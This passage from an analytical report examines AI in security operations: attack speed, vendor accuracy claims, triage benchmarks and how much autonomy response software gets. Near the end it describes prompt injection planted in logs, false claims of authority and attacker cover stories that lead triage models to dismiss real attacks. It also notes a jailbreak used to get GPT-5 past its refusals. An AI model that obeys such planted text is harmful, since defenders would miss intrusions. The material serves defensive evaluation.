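Parts of this operation were still very fast. The attacker used the login code 69 seconds after the employee sent back the web address containing it. Blocking that login would have required automatic rules or a very quick response, but a phone call to the real acquaintance at any time in the previous day could also have prevented it. In April 2026 CrowdStrike caught the same group using a similar trick on a British think tank, this time posing as staff of a German ambassador. The group broke into the account less than four hours after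 sending its phishing instructions. CrowdStrike's threat hunters noticed logins through residential internet addresses, and its managed service removed the intruder.

The three cases call for different investments. A law firm worried about Chatty Spider has good reason to buy a faster response. A company with unmonitored virtual machines would probably gain more from collecting their logs. An organization that Cozy Bear is likely to target needs staff who check identities through a separate channel.

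### The August report

CrowdStrike's hunting report covers the year to June 2026, so half of its period overlaps with the February report's. It gives timings for individual attacks but no new average breakout time.

The 2026 report also adds automated attacks to its count. Earlier editions covered only intrusions in which a person was working inside the victim's network, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains. The total rose by about 4%, after a 27% rise in the previous edition. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) warns that the change in what is counted makes a simple multi-year growth chart inappropriate.

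CrowdStrike calls the result a plateau and attributes it to attackers investing in more complex campaigns. It doesn't say whether it recounted the previous year under the new rules. If it did, intrusions of all kinds barely increased while more attackers took up AI. If it didn't, the newly added automated attacks could be hiding a fall in manual ones. The total doesn't support the idea that AI has led to a large increase in intrusions in either case, though the attacks may have become harder to stop.

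Several of the speeds in the report come from ordinary automation. The criminal group Altered Spider compromised more than 300 software packages in one day with malware that used stolen passwords to publish infected copies of other packages. In another case, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests to a victim's AI service in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. The attacker was stealing access to the AI, since the requests probably came from people who had paid the attacker to use it.

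The report's main claim about speed is about how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it is published. This interval differs from breakout time and matters more to the people who install patches than to those who investigate alerts. Of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw, 88% came within 48 hours of the release of public demonstration code. Because this is a share of attacks, a rush to exploit one popular flaw could strongly affect it. In the accompanying blog post, CrowdStrike says that fast exploitation predates the newest AI models, but it expects those models to shorten the interval further.

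CrowdStrike also changed the timing in its example of very fast exploitation. In February, it wrote that Vault Panda and Genesis Panda had first exploited the React2Shell flaw on 5 December, two days after researchers disclosed it. In August, it said the same groups attacked within 24 hours of disclosure. In the opening of its August press release, it counted the 24 hours from the release of demonstration code instead. The groups were quick by any of these measures, but a reader comparing the two reports might think they had become twice as fast.

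The best evidence on response times comes from two groups that steal data from online applications after a vishing call. Neither usually spreads through a network, so their attacks don't affect the breakout average. One is Snarky Spider, which went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The other, Cordial Spider, lost a race against CrowdStrike and one of its customers in February 2026:

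- One minute after capturing an employee's password, the intruder logged in.
- At four minutes, the intruder registered a device to approve future logins, which alerted CrowdStrike's hunters.
- At ten minutes, the hunters notified the customer.
- At 16 minutes, the customer removed the device, and at 19 it ended the intruder's sessions, before any data had left.

CrowdStrike highlights the four minutes it took to detect the intruder, but the customer took 19 minutes in total to remove them. Nearly half of that time passed after the hunters had finished investigating and told the customer. Letting software end the sessions immediately would have saved up to nine minutes, more than an instant investigation would have. Against an intruder as fast as Snarky Spider, the same response would have been about 15 minutes too late.

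Yet the faster theft in these examples was by Snarky Spider, which downloads files by hand, while Cordial Spider probably uses a custom program. Both groups save time mainly because a single login gives them access to many applications at once.

### Agents on the attacking side

CrowdStrike's hunters do see much more activity by AI agents. In its August report, the company says that agents now trigger leads (events that may deserve investigation) at 2.5 times the rate people do. In its press release, however, it says that leads from agents "grew at 2.5x the rate", which is a claim about growth. If leads from people grew by 10% and leads from agents by 25%, the second claim would be true even if agents still triggered only a small share of all leads.

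Most of these leads may also be harmless. Employees use coding assistants and other agents that run commands and open files, and CrowdStrike says in its blog post that the growing use of these tools makes malicious activity harder to tell from expected behavior. The figure is useful evidence that SOCs have more to sort through, but it doesn't measure how many attackers use agents.

At Fal.Con in September, Meyers said CrowdStrike had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). One of them, Revenant Spider, used an agent in a ransomware operation. This is a large change from February, when the company's analysts saw no adoption at scale.

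The 26 are groups, though, and Meyers didn't say how many intrusions they carried out with agents, so a group that tried an agent once could count the same as one that uses agents every day. CrowdStrike follows more than 290 named groups, so if all 26 are among them, about one in eleven was using agents that month. Some of the increase may come from analysts learning to recognize agents, but that probably isn't the main reason, because the number rose from fewer than 26 in a year to 26 in a month.

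Meyers's most detailed example was Vault Panda, whose agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds, while CrowdStrike watched it learn from the results. A person can also work out a new approach when one fails, which a script usually can't, but needs time to read the output and type. A script can run commands faster than the agent did.

Meyers compared this with the 29-minute average and called it an entire intrusion carried out in minutes. But the 29 minutes are an average breakout time, while the 58 minutes cover a whole operation, for which he gave no breakout time. The number of commands may matter more. If a defender had stopped this agent after ten minutes, it would already have run about 190 commands, whereas a person typing two a minute would have run 20. Many of the agent's commands may have failed or achieved little, but if agents work at this rate, a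 ten-minute response will leave defenders with more to investigate and repair, even if breakout times stop falling.

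## How accurately AI triages and investigates alerts

A faster investigation helps defenders only if it reaches the right conclusion. CrowdStrike says its triage agent is right more than 98% of the time. In public tests, AI models have scored from 4% to 98%, depending largely on the task and how much help they received.

### CrowdStrike's 98%

When CrowdStrike (2025) launched the triage agent, it claimed "over 98% accuracy". According to a footnote, this is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of Falcon Complete's experts. In a blog post the same day, CrowdStrike called it an "agreement rate", which is a better name.

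CrowdStrike trained the agent on past decisions by the same team of analysts it was compared with, so the accuracy figure mainly shows how well the agent imitates that team. If the analysts routinely dismiss one kind of attack by mistake, an agent that has learned to do the same will count as accurate. Comparing software with experienced analysts is still reasonable, because live alerts don't come labeled with the correct answer.

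CrowdStrike doesn't say how many alerts it compared, how many were real attacks, or whether the agent's errors were needless escalations or missed intrusions. Across Falcon Complete's 100,000 alerts a week, a 2% disagreement rate would mean about 2,000 decisions a week. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, a later data sheet, reports the same 98% for an agent that now also triages identity and cloud alerts, but gives no sign that the company tested the agent on those alerts.

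In the data sheet, CrowdStrike also promises "75% faster answers" from Charlotte AI's chat tool. The figure comes from a survey of early adopters, who may have guessed how much time they saved. When CrowdStrike announced its parallel investigations in September 2026, it promised "verdicts defenders can trust" but published no accuracy figure for them.

### When real attacks are rare

Even if the 98% accuracy figure is correct, most of the alerts the software flags can be false alarms. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks, and its software judges both attacks and harmless alerts correctly 98% of the time. It catches 9.8 attacks a day on average, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, or about 200, so fewer than 5% of the alerts it flags are real attacks.

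In general, the share of flagged alerts that are real is

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

where *r* is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, *s* is the share of attacks the software catches, and *f* is the share of harmless alerts it wrongly flags. The table keeps the software the same (*s* = 98%, *f* = 2%) and changes only how common attacks are.

| Real attacks among all alerts | Real attacks among flagged alerts |
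|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

Overall accuracy hides the problem. In the example, software that dismissed all 10,000 alerts would be right 99.9% of the time and catch nothing.

The 98% system is still useful. It reduces the number of alerts analysts have to review from 10,000 to 210. At five minutes per alert, that cuts review time from 833 hours to 17.5, but the company misses one attack every five days as a result.

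Attacks make up far less than one in a thousand of the leads CrowdStrike's threat hunters work with. ASIS International cites 14 million leads a day and 36,000 notifications a year, which is about 7 notifications per million leads. If each notification came from a single lead, software that was right 98% of the time would flag about 280,000 harmless leads a day to find fewer than 100 real ones.

A notification can summarize many leads, so the true odds are probably better than that. But no single filter with 98% accuracy could produce such a short list. The two totals also don't show how many attacks were among the leads CrowdStrike discarded.

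### Filtering in layers

Security teams handle this problem by filtering events in stages. CrowdStrike says its platform generates nearly four trillion events a day, or roughly 290,000 for every lead. Fast rules and statistical models discard most of them, and slower, more thorough methods examine the rest. Each stage examines fewer events, and a larger share of them are attacks, so the same error rate produces fewer false alarms.

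In the example, suppose a second check is also right 98% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It reduces the 210 flagged alerts to about 14, of which 9.6 are real attacks, so the share that are real rises from under 5% to about 71%. But missed attacks double, from one to two every five days, because both checks must now flag an attack before it reaches an analyst.

Independent checks are hard to achieve because two agents that use the same model to search the same logs will probably make some of the same mistakes. If the second check removed only half of the false alarms, about 9% of the remaining alerts would be real. A better second check uses different evidence, such as the accounts clerk's sleeping laptop, which showed that someone else had logged in.

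Correlating alerts helps in a similar way. One failed login means little, but innocent users rarely have several failed logins followed by a successful one from a new address and a search for file servers. Correlation can also make up for weak triage. If an intrusion sets off five alerts and the software catches each one 60% of the time, independently of the others, it misses all five in about 1% of intrusions.

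The number of false alarms a company should accept depends on their cost. If reviewing an alert costs $10 and missing an intrusion costs $1 million on average, an alert is worth reviewing when the chance that it is a real attack exceeds one in 100,000. At those prices, the 200 false alarms in the example cost $2,000 a day and the missed attacks cost $200,000. In practice, analysts run out of time long before they can review every alert above that threshold, and too many false alarms can make them miss real attacks. A false alarm also costs much more if it makes software shut down a server automatically.

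### Tests of triage

The AIDA study, by researchers at Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, shows that an agent's design greatly affects how many attack alerts it misses. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Every system used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. AIDA, in which one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third decides, missed 3.1% of them and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

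Much of AIDA's advantage probably comes from how it searches for evidence and records what it finds, and the challenge may not be the main reason for it. On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA's evidence-gathering agent working alone caught 93% of the attack alerts, the same as the full system, and used less than a fifth as much text. The full system raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

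The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known to do that in advance, but because those rules produced no harmless alerts, the agents rarely had to tell an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule, which is the hard part of detecting intruders who log in with stolen passwords. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from other rules, though five are too few to prove much.

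Attacks were also far more common than in most SOCs. About 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real attacks, and it wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. If only one alert in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its escalations would be real attacks. In a second scenario, with 20 attacks among 337 alerts (6%), AIDA caught 19 and raised two false alarms.

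A well-designed system can still fail with the wrong model. On the 300 alerts, AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1, but with the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 9% of the attack alerts.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency tested triage on 135 network alerts. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 98% of one set. That matches CrowdStrike's figure, but half the alerts in the set were real attacks, as in the top row of the table above. In another set, with 30 false alarms and five attacks, GPT-5 caught four of the attacks.

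### Tests of investigation

Jajodia and colleagues also gave 11 models 25 incidents to investigate, with 229 questions in all. They reworded the questions to avoid giving away the answers, for example by asking whether there was any evidence of port scanning instead of who had done it. The best model answered every question correctly in only eight incidents. Difficulty made a large difference, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answering 87% of the questions about computer memory in easy cases and 33% in hard ones.

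AI models did poorly on *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a test that CrowdStrike built with Meta. It has 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malware running in a CrowdStrike test environment and 588 about threat intelligence reports. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat intelligence questions correctly. Some news reports, such as one by Cyber Security News, give 15–28% for malware because they were published before a bug that Microsoft found was fixed.

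These scores are a poor guide to today's agents. The models tested predate GPT-5, and when a question had several right answers, finding only some of them earned no credit. Random guessing would have scored under 1% on the malware questions, and small models still scored only about 17–26% on them in *CT0* (2026). Deason and colleagues didn't test triage, and they warn against treating the scores as predictions of accuracy in a real SOC.

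Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an analyst's work. It simulates eight attacks on a fictional company and has agents search 57 tables of logs to answer 589 questions. An agent that misses the answer can earn partial credit for finding a step toward it. GPT-4o scored 0.293 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the published results, scored 0.606. Microsoft uses the test to find weaknesses in its own security products.

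Newer models do much better when they have questions to guide them. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public Splunk competition about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, at about 31 cents per attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4%. But both earned about half the points with no access to the data, probably because they had seen the answers in training.

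Two other models in the test are better evidence of real skill. Claude Fable 5 earned 15% of the points without the data and 88% with it, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 18% to 92%. Both got most of their points by searching the data, although recognizing a clue in the logs could have helped them recall an answer, and for most questions the testers supplied findings from earlier questions.

Models do far worse when they have to find an intrusion without an alert or question to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to flag the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. The same model ranked first of 16 in *CTI-REALM*, scoring 0.637 for writing rules to detect attacks described in threat reports.

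The 3.8% exaggerates the weakness, since an analyst can recognize an intrusion without flagging every event in it. The benchmark also didn't include the newer models in the Splunk test. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI agents for SOCs, so it benefits if customers think an ordinary model isn't enough. According to SecurityBrief, Simbian claims 95% accuracy in customers' live systems and attributes this partly to the software it builds around the models.

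An investigator also has to change course when new evidence contradicts an earlier conclusion. SentinelLabs, the research arm of CrowdStrike's competitor SentinelOne, tested whether AI models could do this with Fast16, an old sabotage malware. According to *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*, only GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages. Opus 4.8, which had narrowly beaten it on the Splunk questions, stalled. The test covers only one piece of malware, but it suggests that a model that scores well on one kind of investigation may not do well on another.

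Some models also refuse some of the work. Fable 5 refused at some point in five of its 93 attempts at the Splunk questions, and Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to get GPT-5 to complete all their incidents. If an agent stops halfway through an investigation, someone in the SOC has to notice and take over.

Current evidence suggests that AI is much better at investigating a known incident than at discovering one. Investigating an alert falls between the two, because the alert gives the agent a place to start but may be a false alarm.

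### Analysts working with AI

The strongest evidence on how people work with these tools is a randomized trial by Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 outside analysts classified 25 emails each. Some worked without AI. Others saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The rest got the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it.

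Analysts who saw the AI agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. Most of the gain came from skipping emails, because Bono calculated the figure as if analysts reviewed only the emails the agent judged malicious and the agent closed the rest. Only about 12% of the emails in his collection were malicious, and the agent classified all of them correctly, so this assumption removed almost nine-tenths of the work.

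That collection contained only 11 malicious emails. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, about 80% of the emails the agent flagged were malicious, and it caught about 80% of the malicious ones. At those rates, analysts using the agent would still find about five times as many malicious emails per minute, but would catch only 70% of them, compared with 79% when working alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a lower rate is expected when analysts review only the emails the agent passes on. The agent passes on 80% of the malicious emails and the analysts recognize 88% of those, or about 70% of the total.

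The analysts' false alarms fell sharply in return. With AI, 88% of the emails they called malicious actually were, compared with 42% without it. The trial shows that people make many mistakes too, so a fair test compares AI with working analysts instead of with perfection.

Bono also planted errors in the agent's verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without AI. He concludes that human review of emails the agent has cleared has little benefit. But the analysts still caught 54% of these attacks, which would all be missed if nobody reviewed the cleared emails. Having people recheck a sample without seeing the agent's verdict might be a better safeguard.

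An experiment with 25 emails also can't show how analysts use AI over months of ordinary work. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a large university's SOC, where they built an AI companion and studied its use on live cases. The analysts, mostly students, relied on formal procedures and on local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. Tests built on a fictional company can't show how well an AI system would use such knowledge or perform without it.

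### What an independent test would have to measure

CrowdStrike's 98% and its time savings come from the company's own figures, and Simbian's 95% comes from Simbian's. Microsoft's trial is more informative because Bono published its design and some unflattering results, but it is still a vendor's test of its own product. The academic tests are more independent, but they cover models and experimental systems, not the products customers buy.

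An independent test of Charlotte AI or a competitor would run it on several customers' live alerts, with attacks as rare as they normally are. The testers would report missed attacks and false alarms separately, along with the number of alerts left for people to review. They would also have analysts work on the same alerts without AI, and measure how long the AI and the analysts each took to reach a correct conclusion.

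Few customers suffer enough real intrusions to measure how many the software misses. Testers would need about 150 attacks, all of them detected, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2%. They would therefore have to stage attacks, including many that use stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools, without telling the vendor what to expect.

Checking a sample of dismissed alerts can't replace testing with staged attacks. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, about one in every 49,000 alerts the software dismisses is a real attack. A reviewer who rechecked 100 dismissed alerts a day and made no mistakes would take about 16 months on average to find a missed attack.

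The testers would also have to repeat the work as products change. When Kassianik and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI verified their account, its score on the Splunk questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. They couldn't tell whether the new account status, a change at OpenAI or something else caused the drop. A customer whose triage agent suddenly became that much worse might not notice until the agent had missed an attack.

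## When software may act without human approval

A customer who trusts an agent's verdicts still has to decide which actions it may take based on them. Requiring a person to approve each containment action may give an intruder time to reach other systems. Without that approval step, the software's mistakes take effect as fast as its correct decisions, sometimes on thousands of machines at once.

### From advice to full autonomy

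Security software can have four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, it only recommends an action, such as disabling an account, and an analyst who agrees does it by hand. At the second, the software prepares the action and waits for an analyst to click a button. At the third, it acts immediately, and an analyst reviews the action afterwards and undoes it if it was wrong. At the highest, the software also closes the case, and people see only samples or totals.

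In September CrowdStrike let customers decide how much each workflow could do without human approval, up to "fully autonomous execution". That is sensible, because a hospital and a software company have different things to lose. But one workflow can contain several actions. A workflow for stolen passwords might end a session, disable an account and isolate a server, and a customer may want to automate the first step but have a person decide on the last. That customer has to split the workflow or set a risk level above which the software needs approval.

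Closing an alert is also an action, and CrowdStrike's and Splunk's agents can both do it without human approval. A company that requires approval for every containment could still have software dismissing alerts about real attacks before anyone sees them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this risk in a simulated network modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own. A language model that triaged alerts there removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also left analysts with no alert about 31–44% of the attacks.

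Canale then limited what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it was at least 90% confident. Under these limits, Google's Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks that the policy left to it in three simulated networks, but it dismissed four attacks in three other networks. The whole system still caught only about 60% of all attacks, and 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had left out of the tuning.

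### Actions that are easy to undo

The usual advice is to automate reversible actions first, because a mistake then does harm only until someone notices and corrects it. Actions vary in how easily they can be reversed, and the table lists some common ones in rough order.

| Action | How to undo it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| End a login session | The user logs in again | A few minutes and perhaps some unsaved work |
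| Isolate a laptop | An analyst releases it | One employee goes offline |
| Disable an ordinary account | An administrator enables it | One employee can't use any system |
| Disable an administrator | Another administrator enables it, if one is left | Repairs slow down, possibly during an attack |
| Shut down a server | Staff restart it and check its data | Everyone who depends on it stops working |
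| Delete data | Staff restore a backup, if they have one | The loss may be permanent |

Shutting down a machine also destroys the evidence in its memory, the consultant Robert Enderle told CSO Online for *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Isolation preserves that evidence and keeps a connection open for investigators, so it is usually the better choice even when a person, not software, makes the decision.

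The design in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) makes this ordering a fixed rule. An agent working alone can take only reversible actions, such as ending a session, and needs a person's authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. For every action it proposes, the agent must also write a script that an analyst can run with one click to reverse it.

Undoing an action doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If software wrongly disconnects a hospital's records system, staff can reconnect it within a minute of discovering the mistake, but a doctor may already have treated a patient without seeing an allergy warning. Actions that are easy to reverse individually can also be hard to reverse in combination. One disabled administrator account is easy to restore, unless the software has disabled all the others too. *SENTINEL-RL* first tests each action on a digital copy of the network to catch such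 problems, such as isolating the only active DNS server, which other computers need to find one another. The test takes time, and it helps only if the copy is up to date.

### Automatic containment in use

Microsoft's security suite, Defender, can already act without human approval to stop some attacks from spreading. Its "automatic attack disruption" feature combines signals from computers, logins, email and online applications into one incident, identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and cuts them off. It can disable an account, or leave it active but have protected computers refuse its connections.

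Microsoft says it keeps the precision of these containment actions at 99% or higher. Precision is the share of actions that respond to a real attack, so at most one in a hundred should be a mistake. By the simple comparison set out earlier, software this precise should act alone unless a mistake would do more than 99 times the damage that waiting would allow. Locking out one clerk will rarely do that much damage. But a vendor can reach 99% by acting only in the clearest cases and letting other attacks through.

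Software acts without approval often enough that even rare mistakes add up. In November 2025 Microsoft said that attack disruption had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts "in recent months", saved more than 270,000 devices and stopped ransomware in three minutes on average. If 1% of those accounts were disabled by mistake, about 5,000 innocent users lost access. In June Microsoft had put the required confidence above 99.99%, which would mean about 50. It hasn't explained why the confidence figure changed or how it counts a saved device. It also claimed in June that customers' likelihood of having their files encrypted had fallen by 300%, which is impossible because a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%.

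An intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company, shows how long an automated response can take without human approval. According to Microsoft, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after first detecting the attack. It spent 102 of those seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response, and 12 carrying out the isolation. That would be fast enough to stop an intruder who needed 29 minutes to break out, but it is nearly five times as long as the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded, which took 27 seconds. The intruder may also have had time to act before the first detection, since Microsoft's timeline shows that the user opened the malicious file at some point in the previous 53 minutes.

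Containment can also leave an intruder with other ways to continue. Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack on a large educational institution in which Defender blocked five compromised accounts on the second day, but the intruder had others. On the fifth day, the intruder used Group Policy, which administrators use to push settings to many Windows computers, to switch off Defender's protections. Defender temporarily stopped computers from accepting new policies, which shielded about 85% of the devices from that change. Ten minutes later, the intruder tried to distribute ransomware through Group Policy but encrypted no machines that way. A parallel attack by another route encrypted a few, though Microsoft says about 97% of the targeted devices escaped encryption.

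Microsoft argues that a SOC working by hand can't keep pace with an attacker operating in minutes, which is fair for the ten minutes between the two policies. But three days passed between the first containment and the ransomware, and Microsoft doesn't say what the institution's staff did in that time. Microsoft's software slowed the intruder, but someone still had to find the remaining accounts. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes a similar Akira attack on a manufacturer. Defender contained one account, and the intruder then obtained an administrator's, possibly from computers outside Defender's protection.

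These are a vendor's success stories with no comparison group. Canale compared human review with automatic containment on 73 simulated attacks. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, which required 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment contained only 17, but its median was 8.9 minutes and it left people six reviews a day. About two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity, and a stricter policy reduced this to 1.3 of 14.

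Automation caught fewer attacks than people did but stopped them much sooner. Half of the attacks that people contained took them longer than 28.7 minutes, almost exactly CrowdStrike's average breakout time, so in a real network some of those successes would have come too late. The software's precision was closer to 90% than to Microsoft's 99%, which makes it much less suitable for disabling administrators' accounts than for ending sessions. It seems better to use both, with software acting in the clear cases and people reviewing the rest.

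### The July 2024 outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that the update disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare services. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

AI didn't make the decision. The update contained detection rules, which CrowdStrike sends from its cloud so that sensors can recognize new attacks without a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these rules are separate from the sensor's AI. But the update was a quick, automatic change by software with deep access to customers' machines, as an AI agent's response can be.

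The crash happened because CrowdStrike had defined a new type of rule with 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mistake went unnoticed for months because every earlier rule of this type, including those in the tests, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent on 19 July required a particular value for that input. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its list and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

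A validation program passed the new rules because it also expected 21 inputs. Two AI agents can share a mistake in the same way. Earlier rules of this type had worked in customers' systems, but that didn't prove the next change was safe.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made the sensor check the length of the list, and added tests with specific values for every input. It now releases new rules to a small trial group, then to successively larger groups of customers. It pauses at each stage to look for problems and can withdraw the update. Customers can choose when and where to install rules. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

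Staged release would probably have kept the July fault from reaching most customers. It also delays protection for customers who get the update last, which is a real drawback when attackers exploit a new flaw within two days. A company can try a new detection rule on a hundred computers first, but it can't wait for an afternoon of trials before isolating a laptop that an intruder is using. The outage is therefore most relevant to systems that write and deploy their own detection rules, as the defending half of CrowdStrike's SafeMind did in NVIDIA's test.

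The outage also shows that rollback works only while the affected machine can still receive the command. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup, so a computer that already had the bad file could crash again before receiving a fix.

### Attacks on the defending AI

An intruder who knows that an AI system reads the evidence can try to influence its conclusions. In the February report, CrowdStrike describes a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse the AI that sorted incoming messages. This is a form of prompt injection, and the analysts write that such techniques haven't yet worked consistently at scale.

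Attackers can also plant such text in logs without breaking in, for example by entering it as the username in a failed login. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested four kinds of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as it classified attack logs, summarized them or recommended a response. The text misled the undefended model 26.6% of the time on average. The best of three defenses, which told the model to treat log contents as untrusted and restricted its answers to fixed forms, reduced this to 11.8%.

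The average overstates how well the defense worked, because two of the four kinds of text almost never worked and an attacker can pick one that does. Even with that defense, false claims of authority got 33% of attacks classified as harmless, and text that imitated trusted output spoiled 38% of the summaries. The summaries matter because a person approving an action at 2 a.m. will probably read little else. If an attacker has shaped the summary, human approval offers less protection than it seems to.

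The figures could exaggerate the risk, because GPT-4o mini is an old model and newer ones may resist attacks better. They could also understate it, because the model had no tools in this test, and an attacker has more to gain from an agent that can search logs and disable accounts.

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Canale had simulated attackers write innocent explanations for their activity in fields they controlled, and these cover stories made the model dismiss even more attacks. Checking the model's confidence and the alert's risk score before accepting a dismissal recovered only about a third of the lost attacks, and attackers who adapted their stories could still get past the check. Having the riskiest alerts bypass the model worked better. In the complete system, an adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, though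 that is a small sample.

Attackers can instead try to make the defense overreact. CSO Online reports that Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, built a test network with 18 users and simulated attacks from several of their accounts. Microsoft's attack disruption feature disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, which left the network's central account system inaccessible. Each decision may have been reasonable, since the software detected strong signs of an attack, but a precision figure for individual actions doesn't measure the harm they caused together.

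Enriquez's network was tiny, and a large company would have more administrators and probably some protected accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on and exclude users or devices where their operations require it. However, Microsoft advises against exclusions in its documentation because they weaken protection. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, because an administrator's account that software can never disable will keep the company running after a false alarm but is also the account an intruder would most like to steal.

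### Limits on what the software can do

Narrow permissions are the most dependable safeguard because they work even when the AI is wrong or an attacker has misled it. An agent without permission to disable administrator accounts can't lock all the administrators out, whatever it reads in a log. That limit, like the approval rules, belongs in ordinary code, not in the agent's prompt.

A cap on the number of systems that software may touch limits the damage from repeated or coordinated mistakes. If Enriquez's network had allowed only five disabled accounts an hour without approval, 13 users could have kept working. But a cap can stop a correct response halfway. At the educational institution, Defender had to act against more than a dozen compromised accounts and machines on the fifth day, and it paused policy changes on 700 devices. The cap should depend on the action, because pausing policy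 changes on 700 devices for a few hours may cause less trouble than disabling six administrators.

Time limits help by ending mistaken automatic actions that nobody notices. Defender's new automatic isolation, which Microsoft was previewing in May, applies to employees' workstations and ends after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Analysts can release a computer sooner. The timer could also reconnect an infected computer before the SOC has investigated it, so the period has to be long enough for someone to look.

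Logs let staff trace and reverse the software's actions, but staff also need to know immediately when it acts. Enriquez described an incident in 2025 in which Defender responded to a stolen password by disabling the account and restricting logins on several devices. Analysts didn't realize that their own defenses had imposed the restrictions, so they thought the intruder was spreading and escalated the case to the company's security leadership. Defender marks such incidents with a tag and a yellow banner, which should help analysts who are viewing the screen where these appear.

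New automation can start without the power to act. Microsoft runs its detectors in "audit mode" before releasing them gradually, and a customer can similarly have an agent propose actions for a few weeks while people decide whether to carry them out. The trial would need about 300 correct proposals in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. A SOC with 16 proposed actions a day, the rate in Canale's simulation, could collect that many in under three weeks, but a small company might need years and would have to rely partly on its supplier's record.

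### After VentureBeat's comparison

VentureBeat found in March that neither CrowdStrike nor Cisco had reconciled human approval with machine-speed response. It relied on the capabilities the companies had announced and didn't test the products. It also left Microsoft out of the main comparison, although Microsoft's Defender was already containing attacks without human approval.

After CrowdStrike's September announcement, customers still have to choose between waiting for an analyst's approval and accepting the risk that software will act in error. They can now choose full autonomy for a workflow, but they could already connect the triage agent's verdicts to automatic playbooks in 2025. The new investigations end with response actions ready for an analyst, who in CrowdStrike's words can "start making the call". CrowdStrike has made the choice easier to configure, but it has published nothing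 about how often its autonomous actions are wrong.

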